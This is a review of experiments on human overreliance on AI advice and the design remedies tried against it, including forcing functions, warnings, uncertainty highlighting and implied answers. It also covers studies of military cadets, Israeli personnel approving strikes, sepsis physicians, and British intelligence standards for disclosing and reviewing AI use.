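Holbrook and colleagues have published their data, which may already allow a first estimate. Roughly 140 people worked with each robot, and each person heard it agree six times. About 35% of first answers were wrong, so there should be close to 300 cases per robot in which it agreed with a mistake. Researchers could compare how much confidence rose in those cases across the three robots without recruiting new participants. Finding no difference would prove little, though, because people saw the robots as almost equally humanlike.

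## Which design changes reduce overreliance, and what do they cost?

People accept wrong advice from both plain and humanlike systems, so removing a face or a friendly tone would leave most overreliance in place. Designers have tried changing when the advice appears, what comes with it, or what the user must do before accepting it.

| Remedy | Example for an analyst | How it should help |
|---|---|---|
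| Answer first | The analyst enters a judgement before the AI's answer appears | The analyst has an independent view to compare with the advice |
| Slow down | The AI's answer appears after 30 seconds | The analyst starts thinking about the case while waiting |
| Warn | A notice states that the system makes mistakes | The analyst remembers to check |
| Show uncertainty | Colour marks the words the model was unsure of | The analyst knows where to check |
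| Withhold the direct answer | The system gives its reasoning but not its conclusion | The analyst has to follow the reasoning to get an answer |
| Require questions | The analyst must identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan | The analyst examines a specific weak point |

Of these six remedies, only an uncertainty display adds information about which answers are likely to be wrong, while the others depend on the analyst to find the errors.

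### Thinking before seeing the advice

Doctors used cognitive forcing functions before they had AI. These are devices, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis, that interrupt a quick judgement and make the doctor reason through the case. Results in medicine were mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had learned to counter cognitive errors made fewer mistakes in written cases. In another study, training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors.

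Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered before seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The button was meant to avoid the resistance that unrequested advice can provoke.

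| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than waiting.

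Overall accuracy hardly changed with forcing. People caught more of the AI's errors, but they also seem to have rejected slightly more of its good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. At those rates, forcing would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than about one case in five.

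Buçinca and colleagues also used a questionnaire to check whether the benefit depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who correctly chose both the ingredient and the substitute from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier step of finding the ingredient.

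Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) had 373 participants judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence and found that three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who scored low on the same trait. *Who Does What?* (2026), which examines the roles language models play in decisions, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. It also mentions alert fatigue among doctors, who stop paying attention when a system interrupts them too often.

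### Warnings about errors

A warning takes less effort to build than a forcing design and hardly interrupts anyone. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings with students and online volunteers. Participants played doctors deciding whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and mislabelled ten, all with the same 60–40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

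The table gives error rates for the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

| Experiment and message at the start | Errors with the AI on | Errors later, with the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
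| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

The direct comparison does not support Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stating the error rate worked better than stating the accuracy rate. The 13% and 20% in the first two rows did not differ significantly, and in the second half of the AI-assisted samples the p-value was 0.997. The group that read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than the group with no figure, but only in that second half.

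The evidence that a general warning helps is inconsistent. The warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment, but in the third, which used almost the same procedure, it made no significant difference while the AI was on. After the AI was turned off, warned participants no longer differed significantly from people who had never had its advice, whereas unwarned participants did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so it is uncertain whether the warning had a lasting benefit.

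Ignorance of the AI's error rate was probably not the main cause of overreliance. In the first experiment, people who had seen no figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its wrong advice more often than the other groups did. Learning which samples it got wrong might have helped them more. Blanchard and colleagues report in their review that describing where a system tends to fail improved error checking and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task. A general warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes", did not change how medical students used diagnostic advice.

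The tissue task also obscures the main drawback of warnings, which is that they may lead people to reject good advice. Most samples were so easy that people made almost no errors on them, with or without AI, so warned participants could still recognize good advice. On a hard question, an analyst who becomes more suspicious may not be able to tell whether the advice is good.

### A disclaimer, highlighting and implied answers

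In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) used harder questions and counted both kinds of error. They recruited 400 Americans online and asked each to answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate, from photographs, the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The advice was right half the time on the logic questions and ranged from far too low to far too high on the jars.

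One group saw the plain advice, and each of the others saw it with one change:

- **Disclaimer:** a closing sentence asked people to verify the information, because the model might not know their full context.
- **Uncertainty highlighting:** red or pink marked the words the model had been unsure of while writing.
- **Implied answer:** the advice argued for an option without naming it, or left out the last step of the calculation.

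The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, any movement towards the AI's figure counts as following the advice, and advice is "good" if it would have improved the person's estimate.

| Advice | Logic: followed right advice | Logic: followed wrong advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
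| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

The first row shows that answering first doesn't always prevent overreliance. Everyone had committed to an answer, yet people with plain advice still switched to the AI's wrong answer in 56% of the logic cases where they could have.

On the logic questions, highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced overreliance. People with these designs also followed correct advice less often, although chance could explain that drop. On the jar task, implied answers significantly reduced the use of both good and bad advice. When following is defined as moving more than half the distance to the advised figure, the implied-answer group followed good and bad advice equally often, 45% of the time.

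Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues measured this by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. The ratio was 1.62 with the disclaimer and 1.17 without it (p = 0.04). But this was the only significant result in 12 tests of that ratio, counting three definitions of reliance for the jars, so it could easily be due to chance.

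None of the changes significantly improved final accuracy. On the logic questions, people got 36% right before the AI's advice and 46% right after it. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it.

Highlighting may have failed because a model's uncertainty about a word is different from its uncertainty about the answer. The stronger red marked words the model had given a probability below about 37%. A model that could equally well have written "roughly", "about" or "around" gives each a low probability, even if it gives the number that follows a high one. Participants didn't know how the system chose the colours.

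Implied answers may fail because they withhold information people could use to check the advice. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers, but complete solutions reduced it more. That fits the maze experiments, where people could spot the error when they saw the full route pass through a wall.

### Confidence after a poor decision

Bo and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence on a five-point scale before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people had followed wrong advice or rejected right advice than when they had judged the advice correctly (p = 0.02). When the groups were analyzed separately, this pattern was significant only with highlighting, which was intended to convey doubt.

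The disclaimer also had a better effect on confidence. Among people who followed the AI, confidence rose less when the advice was wrong than when it was right (again, p = 0.04). In the jar task, only implied answers produced a significant difference in this direction.

### Answers that express doubt

A model can also express uncertainty in words, with phrases such as "I'm not sure." These phrases helped people in the medical search experiment, but whether they work elsewhere depends on when the model uses them.

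Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. Its hedged answers are right half the time and its unhedged answers 89% of the time, so a hedge is a good reason to check. If the model placed the same number of hedges at random, hedged and unhedged answers would both be right about 80% of the time, and the hedges would make readers warier of some answers for no reason.

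Ibrahim and colleagues warn that language models often sound confident by default and do not express uncertainty reliably. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues review, researchers matched a model's explanations to its internal confidence, which narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. Telling the model to "sound less certain" would not achieve this, because it would change the wording of right and wrong answers alike.

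### Questioning procedures

Questions can direct people's attention to a particular weakness. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 online participants and five writing tasks based on long documents. GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft for each task, and the researchers had planted an error in three of the tasks. Before giving feedback on the draft, participants answered one of two kinds of question about the plan, both kinds or neither. One kind asked them to identify the assumptions behind each step, and the other asked how the result would change if a key step were different.

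People who answered the assumption questions accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than those who answered the "what if" questions. But neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions, so the simple comparison doesn't show that the procedure helped. Answering both kinds of question didn't significantly help either.

A second analysis, which adjusted for participants' traits and task difficulty, makes the result harder to interpret. In this analysis, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high with assumption questions as with no questions. By simple averages, the assumption group was the most accurate and the "what if" group the least. The adjusted analysis reverses that order, and also reverses which tasks were hardest. If the adjusted model accidentally predicted inaccurate feedback, that would explain both reversals, and would mean the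 assumption questions helped. Ghosh and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. Until somebody checks the data, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

The results suggest that the choice of question matters. Looking for a hidden assumption keeps the reader's attention on the plan, while imagining a different plan may distract the reader from an error in the current one. AI critics and debaters supply the objection instead of leaving the reader to find it.

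### Is it a bias to follow the AI?

Every remedy so far is based on the assumption that people follow AI advice too readily. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, disputes how researchers reach that conclusion. In the classic demonstration of anchoring, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are African. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. The wheel's number was irrelevant to the question, but advice from an AI that is usually right is informative, so moving towards its answer can be sensible even when that answer turns out to be wrong.

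Collins applies this to two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases consistent with that figure. In the first experiment's main task, the AI was right only 58% of the time. Workers who had 25 seconds per prediction rejected more of the AI's deliberately wrong predictions than those who had 10 seconds, and Rastogi and colleagues interpreted this as weaker anchoring. Collins replies that people who believed an apparently well-supported claim of 85% accuracy were not biased. The effect of extra time was also barely statistically significant.

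The second experiment tested different ways of allocating time. One version gave people 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 when it was confident, which should have focused their effort where errors were most likely. But whenever a design led people to follow fewer wrong predictions, they also followed fewer right ones, and accuracy stayed about the same.

With a more accurate AI, the same trade would reduce accuracy. Suppose an analyst's own yes-or-no judgements are right 65% of the time, an AI's are right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in about 40% of cases, and the AI is right in three quarters of those. An analyst who always follows the AI is right 85% of the time. If a warning leads the analyst to reject the AI's answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, overreliance falls by half and accuracy falls to 75%. Rejecting advice improves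 accuracy only if more than half of the rejected answers are wrong, so the analyst needs some way to recognise wrong answers.

Collins argues that people usually follow AI too little. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. That finding fits his view where the AI was better, because people must have overruled it in the wrong cases, but it points to overreliance where people were better.

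Collins's objection is strongest for routine predictions with a known success rate. On an intelligence question, an analyst may have a source the AI lacks, or an adversary may be trying to deceive the AI. In either case, the AI's past accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is right this time. Even if nobody is to blame for following a system that is usually right, its errors still end up in the report. An organisation can therefore accept Collins's point about bias and still want a remedy that helps analysts choose which advice to reject.

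### What the remedies cost

Experiments by Buçinca, Bo, Ghosh and their colleagues measured several drawbacks. The table omits Vicente and Matute's warnings because their task could not measure how much good advice people would reject.

| Remedy | Time and effort | Users' opinion | Use of good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, wait or request | 30 seconds per case for the wait; the task felt no harder | More complex than immediate advice | Probably slightly lower |
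| Disclaimer | About the same time as plain advice | Less helpful than plain advice | No clear change |
| Highlighting | Longer | Less helpful and less accurate; gave people less confidence | Lower on logic questions, but not significantly |
| Implied answer | Longest, nearly double on the jars | Less helpful than plain advice | Significantly lower on the jars |
| Assumption questions | No significant rise in workload | Less helpful than "what if" questions | No significant change |

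More time did not lead to better judgement. Implied answers took the longest and the disclaimer took the least time, but only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance.

Users' preferences are a poor guide to which design reduces overreliance. In the meal experiment, people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Ghosh's participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, but the group that received them accepted more faulty drafts than any other group. An agency that chose its tools by satisfaction survey could end up with the one that reduces overreliance least.

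Even a 30-second delay on each of 200 alerts would take up 100 minutes of an analyst's day. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people may accept output unchecked when a task demands more time and attention than they have, so a design change that takes up both could increase overreliance. People also learn to ignore a warning that never changes, but Bo's participants typically finished in under ten minutes, too soon for that to happen.

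Designers can limit these drawbacks by interrupting users only when it matters, such as when a case has high stakes or, as in the trust-adaptive experiments, when the user trusts the AI too much. This requires a reliable signal of when to interrupt.

Whether a remedy is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose people behaved as in the meal experiment, but with an AI that was wrong in only 10 of 100 cases. Forcing would prevent about 2 errors and cause 4 or 5, so accuracy would fall. It could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong target did far more harm than taking a second look at a right one. At those rates, each error that forcing prevented would have to be at least 2.4 times as harmful as each error it caused.

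## Do the findings hold for trained analysts at work?

Students and online volunteers took part in nearly all the experiments on those remedies. An analyst at work usually knows more about the subject, faces worse consequences for a mistake and has colleagues who check the draft. Expertise may help an analyst spot a wrong answer, but it may also make the analyst too quick to dismiss a right one. Colleagues may catch errors in the draft, though an analyst who counts on them to do so may check less carefully.

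The earlier studies of working analysts don't answer this question, because neither Rajhans's study of security analysts nor Anthropic's trial with data analysts measured how often participants accepted wrong advice. Experiments with officer cadets, serving military personnel and doctors add some evidence, though none put real lives at stake.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues had reasons to expect military personnel to be either less or more careful with AI. Officers under pressure to act fast might leave more of the judgement to a machine. But cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, study AI and expect to rely on it in combat, which might make them more careful.

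In May 2025, 236 cadets judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds for each of ten aircraft, with some features hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, and the cadets could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

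The comparison group came from an earlier experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same task in 2022. Kahn and colleagues picked the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Switched when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
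| Switched when the adviser was "still in testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer (easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public, and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to either group. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper's summary statistics give different overall switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, without explaining the discrepancy, but both sets of figures show the cadets switching less.

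The last row includes rounds where the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. Kahn and colleagues also modelled only the easier rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusting for differences such as age and sex. They estimated that cadets would follow the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The real difference may be larger, because wrong advice can only mislead people whose first answer was right, and the cadets probably gave more right first answers.

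Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice as often as the public did, in about 44% and 45% of rounds. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them readier to take good advice. But the researchers appear to have counted cadets as rejecting correct advice when they were already right and so did not switch. The AI should have been right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, so the 229 reported rejections would mean that cadets turned down almost nine in ten correct recommendations. That seems unlikely, because the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft, and correct advice should usually have matched their first answer. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that cadets accepted wrong advice less often, but little evidence about whether they rejected correct advice more often.

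### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' results, but accept that they cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its students. Only 236 of the 529 cadets whom the course director invited completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit, and these volunteers may have been more interested in the task than their classmates. The public sample also came from nine countries, including China and Russia, and answered three years earlier, before chatbots became everyday tools.

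Many members of the public may not have understood the task or tried hard, which could also explain the difference between the groups. They scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two possible answers, even though the practice rounds had no time limit. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference between the groups after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of skill and don't measure effort later on.

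The cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers called the adviser extensively tested, whereas the public ignored the description. The cadets' response was sensible, since a tested system should be more reliable, but it could not make them more accurate in this experiment because both kinds of adviser were right equally often. Trained users may be especially responsive to a claim that a system has passed its tests, so an agency that makes such a claim needs to be sure it holds for the work its analysts do.

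### A little knowledge of AI

Results from the full nine-country experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), give a different picture of training. Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining familiarity (having heard or read about AI), experience (having used it or written programs) and knowledge (two quiz questions). They estimated how often people at each level would change their answer after advice from an AI.

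| Background in AI | Switching at the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined score | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with some background in AI followed its advice most, and those with the least or the most background followed it less. They conclude that automation bias is greatest among people with limited knowledge of AI.

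The evidence is weakest for the right-hand side of that curve. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, and three quarters had a combined score below about 0.31. Judging by the published coefficients, the 16% in the last row is the prediction for a perfect score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score anyone achieved, the same model predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people who knew nothing about AI.

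Switching also differs from automation bias, because the advice was right or wrong at random and a switch counted the same whether it corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer. A separate analysis comes closer to measuring judgement. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, about half the relevant switches were improvements for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with extensive background. People who know more about AI may therefore use its advice better, even if they use it about as often as others do.

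The curve does not clearly explain the cadets' results. Their average score was 0.41, on a slightly different version of the scale. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, switching peaks at about 0.42, so the cadets should have been among the people most inclined to follow the AI. But the raw averages peak at around 0.2, which would put the cadets past the peak. In Kahn and colleagues' analysis, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice, although that analysis looked only for a straight-line relationship.

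Neither study taught anyone about AI. People who had read about AI may already have been more enthusiastic about it, so the curve can't show that a short course would make a novice rely on AI too much. The curve is still a reason to test analysts after a course, including some wrong advice in the test, instead of assuming that any course helps.

### Military personnel and strike decisions

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, reports two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system that the military uses in targeting. The abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked heavy harm to civilians and their property. Explanations reduced this aversion.

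In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, and criticises legal scholars for assuming that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends.

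The result is a useful correction to that assumption, and the sample is far larger than in most studies of professionals. But the study compares officers' approval of strikes based on AI information with their approval of strikes based on human information. If they approve too many strikes on advice from human colleagues and slightly fewer on advice from an AI, they could show algorithm aversion and still accept too much wrong advice from the AI. Whether a strike is worth the risk to civilians is also partly a moral question with no agreed answer, so lower deference to AI may be prudent or mistaken.

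The finding on explanations has the same limit. Extra detail made officers as willing to act on AI information as on human information. In earlier experiments, explanations often made laypeople more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. A reader commented under Schneier's post that the source data appeared only in the second of the two experiments. If so, other differences between the experiments may explain some of the change.

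The pace of work in a real command post could make individuals less cautious. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies a hundred targets a year with an AI system that produces fifty a day. An officer who spent 20 minutes on each of those fifty targets would need almost 17 hours. An experiment in which participants judge a few cases, with no others waiting, can't show whether they would stay cautious under that workload.

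Commanders also decide how much error to tolerate. Early press reports suggested that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on targets generated by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the way operators used Lavender reflected the confidence levels their commanders had accepted. They warn that standing orders could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such an order may act on a wrong recommendation without having any automation bias.

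### When AI has authority

Professionals may also react to the role an organisation gives an AI. Christopher Whyte, who studies national security at Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. Participants had no AI, an AI decision aid, or an AI with the authority to make decisions itself. The school reports that people hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge. With AI as an aid, they behaved much as they would in a crisis without it.

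Asking for more intelligence is close to the opposite of automation bias, but it can be harmful because there may not be time in a crisis to get another report. The simulations measured how people behaved in a crisis, not whether they detected wrong recommendations, so they can't show that hesitation led to better decisions. They suggest that findings about AI that gives advice may not apply to AI that takes action itself.

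In another of Whyte's simulations, almost 700 emergency and security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia faced foreign interference in an election. The VCU Wilder School describes three versions, in which the attackers were human hackers, hackers who used AI, or an AI that directed the attack. The professionals were most hesitant when an AI directed the attack, and experience and education moderated their reaction only when AI assisted the hackers. A small group who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession acted recklessly instead. The participants were not taking advice from an AI, so the simulation did not directly test overreliance. But it shows that averages for professionals can hide a minority who react in the opposite way, and that experience in a job may not prepare people for an unfamiliar kind of AI.

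The CIA has described AI as a future "co-worker", though an agency could call the same software a tool or a search system without changing its answers. "Co-worker" is a social role that suggests competence and a share of responsibility. In the car-price experiment by Matschak and colleagues, people who held the AI more responsible for the outcome gave up more right answers. None of the experiments described here compared analysts who had a "co-worker" with analysts who had a "tool", so they don't show whether the word is harmful. Whyte's results suggest that what the software is allowed to do may matter more than what it is called.

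### Doctors who changed the advice

Like intelligence analysts, doctors draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, often quickly, and have to answer for the result. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied how 228 American critical care physicians used AI advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors had to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

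The researchers first tested their AI on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. That advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as patients with abnormal readings in many organ systems. The overall average therefore overstated how well the system performed on the cases where doctors most wanted help.

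Each physician then treated four to six complex cases on paper, one of them without AI. Every case had 14 to 16 possible treatments, which a panel of five specialists had rated in advance. The AI advice came in one of three formats.

| Advice | Chose a treatment the panel rated best | Expected if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
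| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The clearest result is that specialist doctors who saw a single AI recommendation did far better than they would have by always following its poor advice. They also did significantly better than doctors who saw options to avoid. No format was significantly better than no AI, although the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077).

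Less directive formats can still narrow what people consider, although the researchers had expected them to protect doctors' independent judgement. Doctors who saw several options to consider chose from the list more often, whether the list was good or bad. Those who saw options to avoid steered away from them even when they were good treatments, choosing them in 4% of such cases, compared with 16% without AI.

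With a single recommendation, doctors also chose the exact treatment the AI named more often, in 27% of cases instead of 8%. They did so about equally whether the advice was good or poor, which looks like ordinary overreliance. But when the advice was poor, many picked a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different use of vasopressors. These choices were far more likely to be among the best treatments than choices further from the recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and suggest that a surprising recommendation made doctors reconsider the patient.

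Anchoring could produce the same pattern. If treatments close to the AI's poor suggestion were so often right, a doctor who was merely pulled towards that suggestion, without reconsidering anything, would also have ended up near the right answer. Seven doctors, five of whom had seen the single recommendation, wrote that the AI had made them think harder or look again, but this is weak evidence that reconsidering explains the pattern. With only six cases, the benefit may also depend on how close the AI's mistakes happened to be to the right answer. The same pull would do harm where the suggestion was far from it.

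The experiment is a reason to record more than whether an analyst accepted or rejected advice. A yes-or-no measure would miss cases where an analyst changes an AI's estimate from "very likely" to "likely", or accepts the suspect it names but rejects the motive it gives. The size of the effect on a hospital ward is unknown, because the doctors were mostly academics who had agreed to join a study of AI, and the experiment used a panel's opinion instead of patients' survival.

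### Standards, disclosure and review

Intelligence agencies cannot wait for perfect experiments, and they already have rules for handling doubtful information, such as ODNI's standards on sources and confidence. Under British standards, analysis should be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. Those standards followed a 2004 official review, which found that key British judgements on Iraq's weapons had not reflected the limits of the underlying intelligence. The review also called for a culture that encourages challenge.

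In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) considered how to apply such standards to AI. They did the research at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, for the government's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. They consulted 30 analysts and officials in interviews and focus groups, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to fictitious AI findings about a threat to an election.

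The officials examined the AI's findings much more closely than they usually examine other sources. They trusted it more to detect that something had happened than to establish why, and they wanted other evidence before taking serious action. This fits the wariness in the Israeli experiments. But the officials knew that researchers were watching them, as Hughes and colleagues point out. The exercise also ended in January 2024, when few of them can have used such systems much at work. Hughes and colleagues expect the demand for reassurance to fall as AI becomes familiar.

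They advise analysts to assess uncertainty in stages, starting with technical measures such as a model's error rates and the origin of its training data. These are reduced to two ratings, one for accuracy and one for past consistency, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating helps the analyst choose the standard terms for likelihood and confidence in the final report. Readers who want more detail can ask for it.

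The single rating is quicker for ministers to read than a page of statistics, but it can mislead them in the way the sepsis model's average did. Suppose six in seven of a model's cases are routine, and it is right in 95% of those but in only 60% of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but a minister deciding an unusual case needs to know the 60% figure. The analyst should therefore rate the model's record on similar questions wherever such a record exists.

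Participants in the British study generally thought that most final reports need only say that AI was used, because the analyst is responsible for judging the AI's limits. One feared that details about particular tools would lead readers to give those tools more weight. Hughes and colleagues recommend formal guidance on when to mention AI. A mention may be a distraction if AI only helped to confirm a source, but readers need to know about it if the conclusion depends on it.

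Analysts can disclose an AI's contribution only if they recognise it. Few of the data analysts in Anthropic's trial mentioned the agent when they justified their choices, so a disclosure rule that relies on analysts' own accounts would leave much of an AI's influence unreported. A saved record of the prompts, answers and rejected options would better meet the British requirement for auditable work. It would also let a reviewer see which alternatives the analyst never considered.

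Review protects against AI errors only if the reviewer has some independence from the AI. A reviewer who checks a draft against the original sources may catch mistakes that a reviewer who asks the same AI assistant to check it might miss. Several participants in the British study suggested using AI to challenge assessments or other models' output, which is similar to the aim of IARPA's REASON programme. That could help if the AI draws on different evidence, but two systems with the same training may miss the same errors.

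Hughes and colleagues warn that corroborating AI output by hand could take as much time as the AI saves. But analysts who refuse to use AI may miss a warning if they can't read all the relevant material. An agency might reasonably require full corroboration of the few claims a conclusion depends on and accept lighter checks on the rest.

### What the recommendations rest on

Advice to agencies often mixes experimental findings with the judgement of experienced people. These justify different degrees of confidence, even when they agree.

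| Recommendation | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Train analysts in the limits of AI | Professional judgement, and a comparison of cadets with civilians that did not randomise training |
| Show the information behind a recommendation | Experiments with military personnel, which measured willingness to approve strikes and not whether approval was right |
| Show one clear recommendation first and more options on request | Professional judgement, prompted by the sepsis experiment, which tested the single recommendation but not this sequence |
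| Seek other evidence for an AI's finding | Professional judgement; in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, source links also reduced laypeople's agreement with wrong answers |
| Describe sources, and separate confidence from likelihood | Professional judgement, informed by the failures over Iraq |
| Report AI uncertainty in standard terms, with detail on request | Professional judgement from the British interviews and exercise |
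| Brief decision-makers on AI before high-stakes meetings | Professional judgement from the British interviews and exercise |

Professional judgement is useful here because people who write and read assessments know where errors enter and what a minister has time to read. But it can be wrong about what works. An experienced CIA officer developed analysis of competing hypotheses, yet the technique did little to improve accuracy in the experiment by Dhami and colleagues.

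That experiment also showed that an intelligence organisation can randomly assign its own staff to different methods. An agency could test disclosure rules or AI training the same way, using past cases with known outcomes and adding wrong advice to some of them. Reviewers could then assess the work as usual, without knowing which drafts contained the planted errors. The agency would learn how often its analysts accepted wrong advice, how often they rejected good advice and how many mistakes the reviewers missed.
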